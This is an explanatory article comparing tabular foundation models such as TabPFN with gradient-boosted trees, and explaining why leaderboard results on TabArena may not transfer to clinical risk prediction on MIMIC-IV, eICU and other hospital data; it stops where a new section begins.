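# Why strong results on generic tabular benchmarks may not carry over to clinical outcome prediction

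## Predicting patient outcomes from tables of hospital data

Clinical outcome prediction means using the data in a patient's record to estimate the chance that the patient will die, develop sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), return to hospital or have some other defined outcome. Hospitals keep most of these data in tables, with a row for each patient or hospital stay and a column for each clinical variable, as *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes. Prediction from such tables is already routine. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 70% of the 2,203 US hospitals in a 2025 survey used AI to predict inpatients' risks. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from their electronic record supplier, 68% had models from other companies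 and 55% had developed their own, and many had more than one source.

People who build or buy these models can use public rankings to help choose among the many available algorithms. *TabArena* is a continuously updated leaderboard that scores prediction methods on a curated set of datasets. In September 2026, a version of TabPFN-3.5 ranked first among 89 methods there, according to its developer's technical report, *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026). A high rank may not mean that a method will work well for a particular hospital's patients. In *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared many of the competing methods on hospital data and concluded that success on generic benchmarks does not transfer directly.

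### From a patient's record to an alert

The five admissions below are invented. Each row lists the data the hospital had 24 hours after the patient arrived. Lactate is a substance whose level in the blood often rises when tissues run short of oxygen, and systolic pressure is the upper blood pressure reading.

| Admission | Age | Lactate (mmol/L) | Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
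| 1 | 34 | 1.1 | 124 | No |
| 2 | 58 | missing | 131 | No |
| 3 | 82 | 2.0 | 105 | Yes |
| 4 | 66 | 1.6 | 142 | No |
| 5 | 71 | 4.2 | 88 | Not yet known |

Developers can build a model from the first four rows because those stays are over. A prediction might matter only for Patient 5, who is still on the ward.

*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how hospital data becomes a prediction. Staff and bedside devices enter measurements into the hospital's databases. Data engineers extract these into simpler tables, and researchers then prepare the tables for a model. Once the model is in use, a new laboratory result or a timer (every 24 hours, say) triggers the same extraction and preparation for the current patient. If the model returns a 31% risk of death for patient 5 and the hospital's alert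 threshold is 20%, for example, the record system shows a flag in the patient's chart, and a nurse or doctor decides how to respond.

The lactate value in row 2 is probably missing for a reason. Albu and colleagues stress that which tests staff order depends heavily on the patient's condition and the hospital's procedures. A missing lactate may therefore mean that nobody was worried. For the smaller clinical datasets in their comparison, Pham and colleagues replaced missing numbers with the column's average in the training data, which would give patient 2 a lactate of about 1.6. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms on equal terms, but it discards any information carried by the absence of a test.

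### MIMIC-IV and eICU

Two public databases recur throughout this research, largely because outside researchers can obtain them after some training and a signed data use agreement.

The data in *MIMIC-IV* come from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Version 3.1 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) covers 364,627 patients who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit (ICU) between 2008 and 2022. They had 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 ICU stays.

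The eICU database covers many hospitals over a shorter period. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) reports 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The hospitals all used a remote monitoring service from Philips, so they are not a random sample of American intensive care. They also did not all record the same things. Only 152 have any data in the drug infusion table, and a significant number have no microbiology results, which staff had to enter by hand.

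Researchers seldom use a whole database. They use hospital, period and selection rules to choose a cohort, the group of patients whose records they use to develop or test a model. That choice alone can change the event rate, the share of patients who have the outcome. In an earlier version of MIMIC-IV, 2.1% of all hospital admissions ended in death, compared with 11.6% of ICU stays at the same hospital over the same years, according to Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*.

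### How an outcome becomes a label

When the outcome is death, the label in the last column of the invented table is almost as simple as it looks, but someone still has to choose the time window. In the same 2023 description of MIMIC-IV, one-year mortality is 24.6% across hospital admissions, more than ten times the in-hospital figure.

Other outcomes take more work to define, and are commonly based on the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign for billing, typically after discharge. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, checked such codes against laboratory results for seven conditions. At a children's hospital in Toronto, 9.2% of admissions had a potassium result above the normal range (hyperkalaemia), but only 0.1% had a matching code. Among children at Stanford, the figures were 6.5% and 1.4%. Leaving mild cases uncoded, which doctors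 may have good reason to do, does not explain the gap in Toronto, where 810 admissions met the study's definition of severe hyperkalaemia and 38 had a code. A model trained on the codes would learn, in good part, which admissions get coded, and that differed far more between the two hospitals than the potassium results did.

An alternative is to use a clinical definition, a rule that combines test results, treatments and times. Such a rule can date the onset of an event, which billing codes usually cannot, but it requires more data and judgement. The surveillance definition of a bloodstream infection from a central line, for example, uses admission records, laboratory and microbiology results, vital signs and imaging reports. Albu and colleagues warn that two people who program the same written definition may produce different labels. A rule might also count an antibiotic order as a sign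 of suspected infection, but an order in eICU's medication table does not guarantee that the patient received the drug.

Timestamps show which data were recorded before the outcome and which after. If a model predicts death when a family has already chosen to withdraw life support and staff are disconnecting the ventilator, it is detecting something the family and staff already know. Albu and colleagues suggest that a mortality label might therefore count contact with or transfer to palliative care, as well as death.

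### Four families of model

Logistic regression is the oldest approach of the four. It multiplies each variable by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total z into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With invented weights of 0.04 for age, 0.6 for lactate and −0.01 for systolic pressure, and a constant of −5.3, patient 5 has z = −5.3 + 2.84 + 2.52 − 0.88 = −0.82, which gives a risk of 31%. The method is still in use. APACHE IV, which intensive care units use to compare their death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were, is a logistic regression on data from the first 24 hours.

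Gradient-boosted trees are built from decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits such as "lactate above 2?" followed by "age above 75?". A single tree is a crude and unstable predictor. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it (Brima and Atemkeng, 2025, *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability*). The combined model can learn interactions that no one specified, such as low blood pressure mattering more when lactate is high. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the usual implementations, and for years they have been the leading models on clinical tables.

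Deep networks for tables pass the variables through layers of learned transformations. TabNet, a well-known example, focuses on a different subset of columns at each step. These networks generally need a fair amount of labelled data for each new outcome.

A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables that needs no fitting to a new one. To predict the risk for patient 5, it would take rows 1 to 4 with their outcomes, together with row 5, and return the risk directly. The labelled rows are its context. The leaderboard's top entry comes from TabPFN, a family of these models.

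### Measuring performance

Developers fit a model on training data and measure its performance on held-out test data. They usually split the data at random, so that of 10,000 admissions, perhaps 8,000 go to training and 2,000 to testing. Because one patient can have several admissions, careful researchers put all of a patient's admissions in the same set, as Pham and colleagues did for their large hospital datasets. Even then, both sets come from the same hospital or hospitals and the same years, and share the same recording habits, so a good score is evidence only about similar patients. Evidence about patients from elsewhere or from a later period requires external validation, in which researchers test the finished model on data from a hospital, region or period not used to develop it.

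Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through one such validation in detail. ADNEX is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. Of these women 434 had a malignant tumour, an event rate of 49%, which is far higher than for most outcomes that hospitals try to predict. A threshold of 10% gives these counts:

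| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk of 10% or more) | 414 | 164 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 |

Three measures come straight from the table.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it leaves alone: 296 of 460, or 64%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome: 414 of 578, or 72%.

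Positive predictive value is the most useful measure for a clinician looking at an alert, because nobody yet knows whether the patient will have the outcome.

All three change when the threshold moves, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, meaning that in 91% of such pairs, the woman with the malignant tumour had the higher predicted risk.

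AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how positive predictive value changes as lowering the threshold raises sensitivity. ADNEX scored 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the event rate, which would be 0.49 for these women but 0.02 in a cohort where 2% of patients die, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without the event rate.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should have the outcome.

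None of these measures can reveal that a column contains information recorded after the time of prediction. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*. Using 422,534 MIMIC-IV admissions, of which 2.0% ended in death, they trained three models to predict death in hospital from only the diagnosis codes of the same stay. The models reached AUROCs between 0.971 and 0.976 on later admissions of patients absent from the training data. The most influential codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. No ward could reproduce these scores, because the hospital finalises the codes only after discharge. Testing on later admissions did not expose the problem, because those rows also contained the finalised codes. Among 92 prominent MIMIC studies that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 made the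 same mistake of using such codes as inputs.

### Ranking, risks and alerts

A hospital evaluating a model needs to check separately whether it ranks patients well, whether its predicted risks are correct, and whether its alerts help at a workable threshold. The answers can differ widely even for one model and one group of patients, as they do for ADNEX.

ADNEX ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but its predicted risks were too low. The women had 23% more malignant tumours than those risks added up to. AUROC does not detect this kind of error. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, even though every woman with cancer would then appear almost certain not to have it.

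Whether the alerts help depends on what staff do with them and on how much harm the mistakes cause. Here an alert means more extensive surgery. A 10% threshold implies that up to nine unnecessary operations are acceptable for each one that removes a cancer, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. Net benefit, a measure that Van Calster and colleagues recommend, subtracts the weighted false positives from the true positives and divides by the number of patients. For ADNEX it is (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.44. Extensive surgery for all 894 women would score (434 − 460/9) / 894, or 0.43.

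The model's benefit was equivalent to about 1.4 extra cancers correctly treated per 100 women, much less than an AUROC of 0.91 might suggest. It spared 296 women an unnecessary operation but missed 20 cancers, which cancel out most of the gain if one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations. The result depends on the threshold. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds of 5% to 40% reasonable for this decision, and ADNEX did better across that range than operating extensively on everyone or on no one.

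## What generic tabular benchmarks measure and which models lead them

A generic tabular benchmark is a collection of unrelated tables on which researchers test many prediction methods under the same rules. Its designers choose the tables, the rows held out for testing, the measure of performance and how much tuning each method gets, then combine hundreds of results into one ranking. All of these choices influence which model ranks first. TabArena is a good main example because it documents them unusually well and includes the newest models.

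### Choosing the tables

*TabArena* kept 51 of the 1,053 tables it considered from 13 earlier benchmarks. Two team members reviewed the tables by hand and rejected duplicates, artificial data, tables derived from images or text, tables with fewer than 500 or more than 250,000 training rows, and data that had not been published for a real prediction task.

The original TabArena also excluded tables with a time order or grouped rows if a realistic test would have to split the data by time or group, for example to predict for a later year or for a hospital missing from the training data. Of the 119 tables that met every other criterion, 68 failed this one. External validation of a clinical model is this kind of test, so the benchmark contains no equivalent of it.

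TabArena's 51 tables have between 748 and 150,000 rows, with a median of 6,497. Many concern customers, credit, house prices or chemistry. Only four are used to predict something about a patient's health: the onset of diabetes (768 rows), the level of risk in pregnancy (1,014), complications after a heart attack (1,699) and readmission among patients with diabetes (71,518). The readmission data come from 130 US hospitals, but TabArena splits the rows at random, so patients from the same hospitals end up in both the training and test sets.

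TabArena's list of tables gives their sizes but not their event rates. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) gives some figures for 11 two-class tables from an older suite, OpenML-CC18. The rarer class made up between 11.7% and 49.5% of the rows. Three of those tables are also in TabArena: bank marketing (11.7%), software defects (19.4%) and the biological activity of molecules (45.8%). All of these rates are far above the 2.1% of MIMIC-IV admissions that end in death. However, the experiment needed at least 1,000 rows of the rarer class, which made tables with rare outcomes less likely to be included, and TabArena's tables on bankruptcy and equipment failure may well have lower rates.

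Older suites differ from TabArena in how much checking and testing went into them. The Grinsztajn suite and TabZilla both come from studies of whether deep networks can beat tree-based models. The figures below are from the TabArena paper, and a range means the paper gives two different counts.

| Suite | Tables | Tables that met TabArena's criteria | Selection by hand | Test splits per table | Settings tried per model |
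|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenML-CC18 | 72 | 9 | No | 10 | 1 |
| TabZilla | 176–196 | 13 | No | 10 | 30 |
| Grinsztajn | 45–47 | 12 | Yes | 1–5 | Up to 400 |
| TabArena | 51 | 51 | Yes | 9 or 30 | Up to 200 |

According to *TabArena*, earlier benchmarks included time-ordered or grouped tables and split them at random. This is arguably worse than leaving them out, because a model can train on later rows and predict earlier ones correctly using information it would not have in real use.

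### Splitting, scoring and tuning

TabArena uses three-fold cross-validation. It divides each table's rows at random into three parts, and each part serves once as the test set while the model learns from the other two. It repeats this with new random divisions, ten times in all for tables with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for larger ones, for a total of 816 splits. Repetition makes the results depend less on chance, but every repeat uses the same rows.

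TabArena's main ranking uses a different measure for each type of outcome. For the 30 tables with two classes, which most resemble clinical outcome prediction, it uses AUROC. It uses log loss, which penalises confident wrong probabilities, for the eight tables with more than two classes, and root mean squared error for the 13 with a numeric outcome, such as a price. AUROC does not detect miscalibrated risks, so miscalibration does not affect the two-class results.

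TabArena runs most gradient-boosted trees and deep networks with their default settings, such as tree depth, and with 200 random combinations of settings. It compares these combinations by cross-validation within the training rows, so the test rows don't affect the choice. It also tests ensembles, which take a weighted average of the predictions from several combinations. In the 2025 paper, CatBoost came first when each method used only its single best combination, but LightGBM and two deep networks, RealMLP and TabM, overtook it when ensembles were used.

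### From hundreds of results to one ranking

The invented results below show why the method of averaging matters.

| Table | AUROC of model A | AUROC of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.799 |
| 3 | 0.850 | 0.849 |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.800 |

A model's average rank is the mean of its places across all the tables. Model A leads with an average rank of 1.25, against 1.75 for model B. But B has the higher average AUROC, 0.837 against 0.813, because A won on three tables by tiny margins and lost on one by a large margin.

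Elo, the rating system from chess, has the same blind spot. It turns wins and losses into ratings, and the difference between two ratings, d, gives the expected share of wins for the higher-rated model:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 200-point Elo lead corresponds to a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 1 / 1.316, or 76%. Model A won three of four comparisons, which gives it a lead of about 190 points. It would have the same lead if it had won those three by 0.05 instead of 0.001. A 200-point lead therefore means that one model is likely to score higher than the other on a given comparison, but the difference may be too small to notice.

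A model's Elo rating also depends on which other models are ranked. The tuned LightGBM ensemble had a rating of 1532 in the 2025 *TabArena* paper and 1404 in the September 2026 table from Prior Labs. Its training time is nearly identical in both, so the ratings most likely come from the same runs and differ because the ensemble was compared with different models.

Normalised scores do reflect the size of a gain, but only relative to the spread of results on each table. In TabArena's version, the best method on each table scores 1, and the median method and everything below it score 0. A model with an AUROC of 0.88 therefore scores 0.8 when the best is 0.90 and the median is 0.80, and so does a model with 0.899 when the best is 0.900 and the median is 0.895.

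TabArena also reports improvability, the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given model's. On the fourth invented table, model A's error (1 minus AUROC) is 0.30 and B's is 0.20, so A's improvability is 33%. Averaged over all four tables, improvability is 8.3% for A and 0.5% for B, so B now leads. Improvability reflects the size of a gain more closely than the other measures do, but it exaggerates differences on tables where models are already almost perfect. For example, going from an AUROC of 0.997 to 0.998 also removes a third of the error.

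### How a tabular foundation model learns and predicts

Most of the models now at the top of these rankings do their learning before they meet the table in question. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe the procedure for the second version of TabPFN, which uses only synthetic tables:

1. A program randomly chooses the basic properties of an artificial table, such as its numbers of rows and columns. It then draws a causal graph, a set of points joined by arrows that determine which quantities influence which others.
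2. For each row, the program feeds random noise into the graph and passes it along the arrows. Each arrow transforms the values, for instance with a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds more noise.
3. The program picks some points in the graph as the columns and another as the outcome. It then makes the table messier, with distortions and missing values.
4. It hides the outcome in some of the rows. The network receives the other rows as context and predicts the hidden outcomes, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the errors.

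The developers repeated this for around 100 million tables, which took two weeks on eight graphics cards. After that the weights stay fixed. For a real table, the network processes each cell using the other cells in its row and then the other cells in its column, and it produces the predictions in a single pass.

What the network learns to approximate is a standard piece of Bayesian statistics, the posterior predictive distribution. McDowell and colleagues write it as:

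p(y | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ

Here x is the new row, y its outcome and D the context. Each φ is one possible process that could have generated the data. The term p(φ) is how common that process is among the synthetic tables, p(D | φ) is how well it explains the context, and p(y | x, φ) is what it predicts for the new row. The integral averages these predictions over all processes, giving more weight to those that are common and fit the context. Training on a very large number of examples lets the network approximate this average without computing the integral.

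Suppose, for example, that only two processes exist and that they are equally common in pretraining. Patients with a high lactate have a 60% risk of death under the first process and a 10% risk under the second. The context has four patients with a high lactate, two of whom died. The probability of those outcomes is 0.6² × 0.4² = 0.0576 under the first process and 0.1² × 0.9² = 0.0081 under the second, so the first gets 88% of the weight. The predicted risk for a fifth patient with a high lactate is then 0.88 × 60% + 0.12 × 10%, or about 54%.

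That answer is only right if the fifth patient's outcome follows the same process as the other four. The formula assumes this because, as McDowell and colleagues explain, the context and query rows in pretraining come from the same distribution. If the fifth patient were in a different hospital, where staff measure lactate in far more people and the 10% figure applies, the model would still return 54%, because its context contains no information about the difference. Gradient-boosted trees fitted to the first hospital's patients would make the same sort of mistake, so the problem isn't specific to foundation models, but pretraining on millions of tables doesn't remove it.

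Developers can partly relax the assumption by changing the synthetic tables. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs adjusted its generator to produce more realistic tables in which the test rows belong to a different group from the training rows. These artificial groups may not resemble real hospitals.

### From the 2025 *Nature* result to the current leaders

In January 2025, Hollmann and colleagues presented a version of TabPFN in *Nature* for tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On 29 classification tables within those limits, its average normalised AUROC with default settings was 0.939, against 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest of the other methods without tuning. Tuning both narrowed the gap, to 0.952 against 0.822. Normalised AUROC runs from 0 for the worst method on each table to 1 for the best, so the difference of 0.187 with default settings could correspond to a much smaller difference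 in actual AUROC. TabPFN was also much faster, taking 2.8 seconds to outperform an ensemble of the strongest competitors that had been tuned for four hours.

TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5 both accept a million rows, a hundred times the earlier limit. Competing models now include TabICLv2 and Google's TabFM. The table below gives selected results from the Prior Labs report of September 2026, covering all 51 TabArena datasets. The tree-based models and RealMLP are tuned ensembles.

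| Method | Type | Elo (95% interval) | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | Foundation model with extra computation | 1910 (1828–2045) | 4.8% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1866 (1801–1953) | 7.0% |
| TabFM+ | System built on TabFM | 1823 (1742–1927) | 5.8% |
| TabFM | Foundation model | 1780 (1685–1879) | 6.1% |
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1631 (1583–1697) | 11.0% |
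| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 1565 (1511–1629) | 11.8% |
| RealMLP | Deep network | 1474 (1433–1517) | 14.3% |
| LightGBM | Gradient-boosted trees | 1404 (1376–1432) | 16.4% |
| CatBoost | Gradient-boosted trees | 1394 (1361–1427) | 16.1% |
| XGBoost | Gradient-boosted trees | 1352 (1322–1380) | 17.1% |

The order of the top four models is uncertain. Their intervals overlap, and TabFM beats TabPFN-3.5 on improvability despite having a lower Elo. Prior Labs attributes most of the improvability gap to two tables, on contaminated hazelnut spread and Polish bankruptcies, where both models have an AUROC above 0.997. This is a fair objection, and it reflects the weakness of improvability described above.

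TabPFN-3.5's lead over gradient-boosted trees is much clearer. It is 462 points ahead of LightGBM, which implies it would win about 93% of comparisons between the two. It is also much faster to fit, with a median time of 1.8 seconds per 1,000 rows against 417 seconds for LightGBM's full search. Users who skip that search get a weaker model than the one in the table. XGBoost with default settings, for example, is rated only 1203.

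Improvability allows a rough estimate of the gain in AUROC. Across the 38 classification tables, the best method on each table had an error on average 18.8% lower than LightGBM's. If LightGBM had an AUROC of 0.85, a reduction of that size would bring it to about 0.88. This estimate favors LightGBM's competitors, because the best method varies from table to table and isn't known in advance.

Prior Labs, which sells TabPFN, has close ties to the TabArena benchmark. *Beyond IID* (2026), a paper on an extended version of TabArena, names four maintainers. Three contributed to TabPFN-3.5, and the fourth helped develop both RealMLP and TabICLv2. The code is public and the paper discloses these interests, but results from people without a competing model would still be useful.

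*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (Cannistraci and Vogt, 2026) supports ranking foundation models above gradient-boosted trees, and TabFM above TabPFN-3. At ETH Zurich, Cannistraci and Vogt tested eight foundation models on 163 tables from TabArena, OpenML-CC18, TabZilla and the Grinsztajn suite, as well as eight clinical datasets. TabFM did best. Even after they replaced half of its layers with a simple linear map, it outperformed tuned gradient-boosted trees and all the other foundation models at full depth, including TabPFN-3. They did not test TabPFN-3.5.

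AIMultiple, a commercial research site, got a different order in its test on 19 datasets. LimiX-2 came first with an Elo rating of 1503, followed by Kumo-Tabular (1438), TabPFN-3.5 (1363) and TabFM (1325), with no significant difference among the top five. Mitra-v2, which is not in the Prior Labs tables, had 977, just below TabICLv2 with 1022, and XGBoost had 527. Elo ratings mean little outside their own ranking. With only 19 datasets, the test is weak evidence about which model leads, but all the foundation models again finished above the tree-based models.

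Such rankings help a team decide which methods to try. A model that beats well-tuned trees on tables about wine, credit and molecules is unlikely to rank highly only because one subject suits it. Prior Labs reports the same order on 274 tables from TALENT, another large collection, with average ranks of 2.95 for TabPFN-3.5, 4.48 for TabPFN-3 and 5.35 for TabICLv2. On a new table of similar size, with training and test rows from the same source, a leading foundation model will probably rank cases at least as well as boosted trees and with much less effort, so it is worth trying one.

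### When the test rows come from a new group or a later period

TabArena's maintainers have since addressed the exclusion of time-ordered and grouped data, and now describe the leaderboards as covering "IID and beyond". IID (independent and identically distributed) is the usual label for data that researchers can reasonably split at random.

The new benchmark, BeyondArena, has 142 tables chosen from 1,128. *Beyond IID* explains that the right split depends on how someone would use the model. To predict the future, all test rows must be later than the training rows. To predict for new customers, countries or hospitals, all rows from the same customer, country or hospital must stay on the same side of the split. When the researchers split two grouped tables at random instead, the resulting model rankings had correlations of only 0.49 and 0.60 with the correct rankings, where 1 would mean no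 change. A random split can therefore mislead a buyer about which model is best, as well as about how good it is.

Foundation models did well on BeyondArena's small tables and on those with random splits. The researchers examined which table properties predicted a worse rank for the best foundation model on each table. When they considered all the properties together, only grouped splits and having more than 100,000 training rows were significant. Size accounted for the apparent harm from time order, as 57% of the time-ordered tables were also very large.

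Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5, released three months later, ranks first overall on BeyondArena, though tuned ensembles of deep networks still lead on grouped, time-ordered and very large tables. When the very large tables are excluded, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best methods on grouped and time-ordered data.

On grouped data, part of that improvement depends on a change to the inputs. BeyondArena normally removes the column that identifies the group when rows within a group can have different outcomes. Prior Labs put it back for its own models, which raised TabPFN-3.5 from sixth place to first on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows (from 1240 to 1288 points). Prior Labs argues that this is fair because the tuned methods already benefit from the groups when their settings are chosen. It also reports that, of the other model families, only TabFM gained from the same change. The test groups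 are new, so the column contains no information specific to them. It presumably helps by showing which training rows belong together, and therefore how much groups differ. Data from a network of hospitals could include such a column to identify the hospital, but in data from a single hospital it would have the same value in every row.

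## How the same models rank on clinical tables

Models can rank differently on clinical tables than on generic benchmarks. Hospital tables may have hundreds of columns with little information about the outcome, and only a few patients who have it. Several studies have compared foundation models with gradient-boosted trees on such tables, using training and test patients from the same hospitals and years, so a change of hospital cannot explain the results. On small clinical tables, the foundation models did about as well as the trees or slightly better. On large intensive care cohorts, the trees usually matched or beat the foundation models unless researchers adapted those models to the task.

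### Twelve public tables and three hospital cohorts

*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* covers the widest range of clinical data. Pham and colleagues compared 16 existing methods, including three foundation models: TabPFN version 2, TabDPT and kNNPFN, a variant of TabPFN. They also tested AWARE, their own method for adapting such models to a clinical task.

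| Data | Rows | Columns | Share in the rarer class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 small and medium public tables | 76–318,438 | 4–49 | 7–47% (two-class tables) |
| MIMIC-IV: sepsis, urinary infection, pneumonia | 24,145–35,885 | about 3,400 | 9–16% |
| eICU: sepsis | 120,442 | 655 | 6.3% |
| eICU: urinary infection | 124,828 | 655 | 1.4% |
| HIPE: apparently readmission | 78,142 | 28,779 | 11.8% |
| HIPE: CPE | 45,333 | 28,566 | 0.2% |

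The intensive care tasks are to predict hospital-acquired infections. For MIMIC-IV, the models use the first 24 hours of a stay to predict infections that begin after a further 24-hour gap. For eICU, they use the first 12 hours. HIPE is an Irish hospital cohort that is not open to other researchers. CPE are gut bacteria that resist some of the strongest antibiotics. Before fitting any model to MIMIC-IV or eICU, Pham and colleagues removed columns that were nearly constant or nearly always empty, and kept at most 500 of the rest.

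Nine of the 12 public tables are classification tasks. TabPFN had a higher AUROC than CatBoost on seven of them, than XGBoost on five, and than LightGBM on five. TabPFN ranked below all three tree-based models on only two tables, which concern readmission of patients with diabetes and treatment plans for COVID-19. Both have more than 100,000 rows, far above the limit of TabPFN version 2, so it could presumably use only a fraction of the training data.

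The intensive care results are less favourable to foundation models. Each cell gives AUROC, then AUPRC.

| Task | XGBoost | CatBoost | TabPFN v2 | TabDPT | TabDPT with AWARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV sepsis | 0.914 / 0.563 | 0.903 / 0.527 | 0.905 / 0.445 | 0.905 / 0.528 | 0.925 / 0.555 |
| MIMIC-IV pneumonia | 0.750 / 0.210 | 0.754 / 0.235 | 0.783 / 0.212 | 0.784 / 0.274 | 0.802 / 0.288 |
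| MIMIC-IV urinary infection | 0.639 / 0.237 | 0.659 / 0.257 | 0.639 / 0.226 | 0.658 / 0.257 | 0.674 / 0.266 |
| eICU sepsis | 0.983 / 0.764 | 0.981 / 0.756 | 0.821 / 0.291 | 0.961 / 0.659 | 0.990 / 0.738 |
| eICU urinary infection | 0.919 / 0.174 | 0.937 / 0.153 | 0.641 / 0.025 | 0.882 / 0.103 | 0.935 / 0.160 |

On MIMIC-IV, TabDPT without AWARE matched or beat CatBoost. On eICU, it did clearly worse than both tree-based models, and TabPFN did far worse still. Even logistic regression (0.922 and 0.126) beat all three unadapted foundation models at predicting urinary infection in eICU.

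AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99 for sepsis are suspiciously high for a prediction. The eICU inputs include diagnoses and treatments from the first 12 hours, and the outcome definition also uses diagnosis codes and treatments, so the infection may already have been recorded in some patients' inputs. The MIMIC-IV inputs include counts of diagnosis codes. Unless those codes come from earlier stays, this is the leak that Ramadan and colleagues demonstrated. Such leaks would inflate every model's score, and they could also affect the ranking, because a tree can pick out one revealing column among hundreds more easily than a search for similar patients can.

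### Why similar patients are hard to find

A model with a limited context cannot process a cohort of 100,000 patients at once. TabDPT and kNNPFN therefore build a separate context for each new patient from the most similar patients in the training data, using 1,024 patients in the large cohorts. The usual measure of similarity is the distance between two patients' rows, calculated by summing the squared differences across columns.

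This gives every column the same influence. Suppose all columns have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, only lactate is related to the outcome, and the rest are independent, normally distributed noise. If two patients' lactate levels differ by two standard deviations, lactate adds 2² = 4 to the squared distance between them. With 499 noise columns, the noise adds about 998 on average, with a standard deviation of about 63 across pairs, so lactate has almost no effect on which patients count as similar. With nine noise columns, the standard deviation is only about 8, so lactate still has some effect. A decision tree largely avoids the problem because it can split on lactate without using the other columns.

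Rare outcomes cause a separate difficulty. If distance is unrelated to the outcome, the 1,024 neighbours of an eICU patient will include about 14 who developed a urinary infection. The neighbours of a HIPE patient will include only two or three with CPE, and about one HIPE patient in ten will get a context with no positive cases.

AWARE replaces the fixed distance with one learned from the outcomes:

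1. A small network gives each column a weight between 0 and 1 for each patient, and multiplies the patient's values by these weights. Columns that don't help with the task should end up with low weights.
2. The network compresses the weighted row into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Training moves patients with the same outcome closer together and pushes the others away.
3. To correct for class imbalance, the training procedure picks patients with the rarer outcome more often, so that each batch contains roughly equal numbers of both classes.
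4. Pham and colleagues train five such networks on different parts of the training data and average their embeddings.
5. For a new patient, the search returns the training patients with the nearest embeddings. A small trained layer, the adapter, adjusts these rows before the foundation model reads them. The foundation model's own weights stay fixed.

The training in step 2 minimises the soft nearest neighbour loss. For patient i in a batch, it is:

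loss = −log( Σ e^(−d(i,j)/T) over patients j with the same outcome / Σ e^(−d(i,k)/T) over all other patients k )

Here d is the distance between two embeddings and T is a constant, which Pham and colleagues set to 0.1. If a patient with sepsis is in a batch with only two others, one with sepsis at a distance of 0.1 and one without it at 0.2, the terms are e^(−1) = 0.37 and e^(−2) = 0.14. The other patient with sepsis accounts for 73% of the total, so the loss is 0.31. If the two distances were swapped, the share would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Reducing the loss therefore places patients near others who had the same outcome.

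For urinary infection in eICU, learned embeddings and column weights raised TabDPT's AUPRC from 0.103 to 0.113. Balanced batches then raised it to 0.151, and averaging and the adapter raised it to 0.160, so most of the gain came from correcting for imbalance. Pham and colleagues also applied the learned search to a plain nearest-neighbour method, which has no pretrained network and predicts directly from the neighbours' outcomes. Its AUPRC rose from 0.056 to 0.155, well above the 0.103 that TabDPT reached without AWARE. For this task, choosing the right patients for comparison mattered more than pretraining on other tables. Pretraining helped more for sepsis in MIMIC-IV, where the nearest-neighbour method reached 0.507 with the learned search and unadapted TabDPT reached 0.528.

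Across the five intensive care tasks, AWARE improved TabDPT's average rank from 8.60 to 1.80 on AUROC and from 6.93 to 2.73 on AUPRC, the best on both measures. XGBoost still had a higher AUPRC than AWARE on three of the five tasks, although on two of those three its lead was smaller than the variation between its repeated runs. AWARE is also less convenient than foundation models usually are, because it needs training for each outcome and each cohort, and its search slows down every prediction.

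### Changing the size, width and balance of the data

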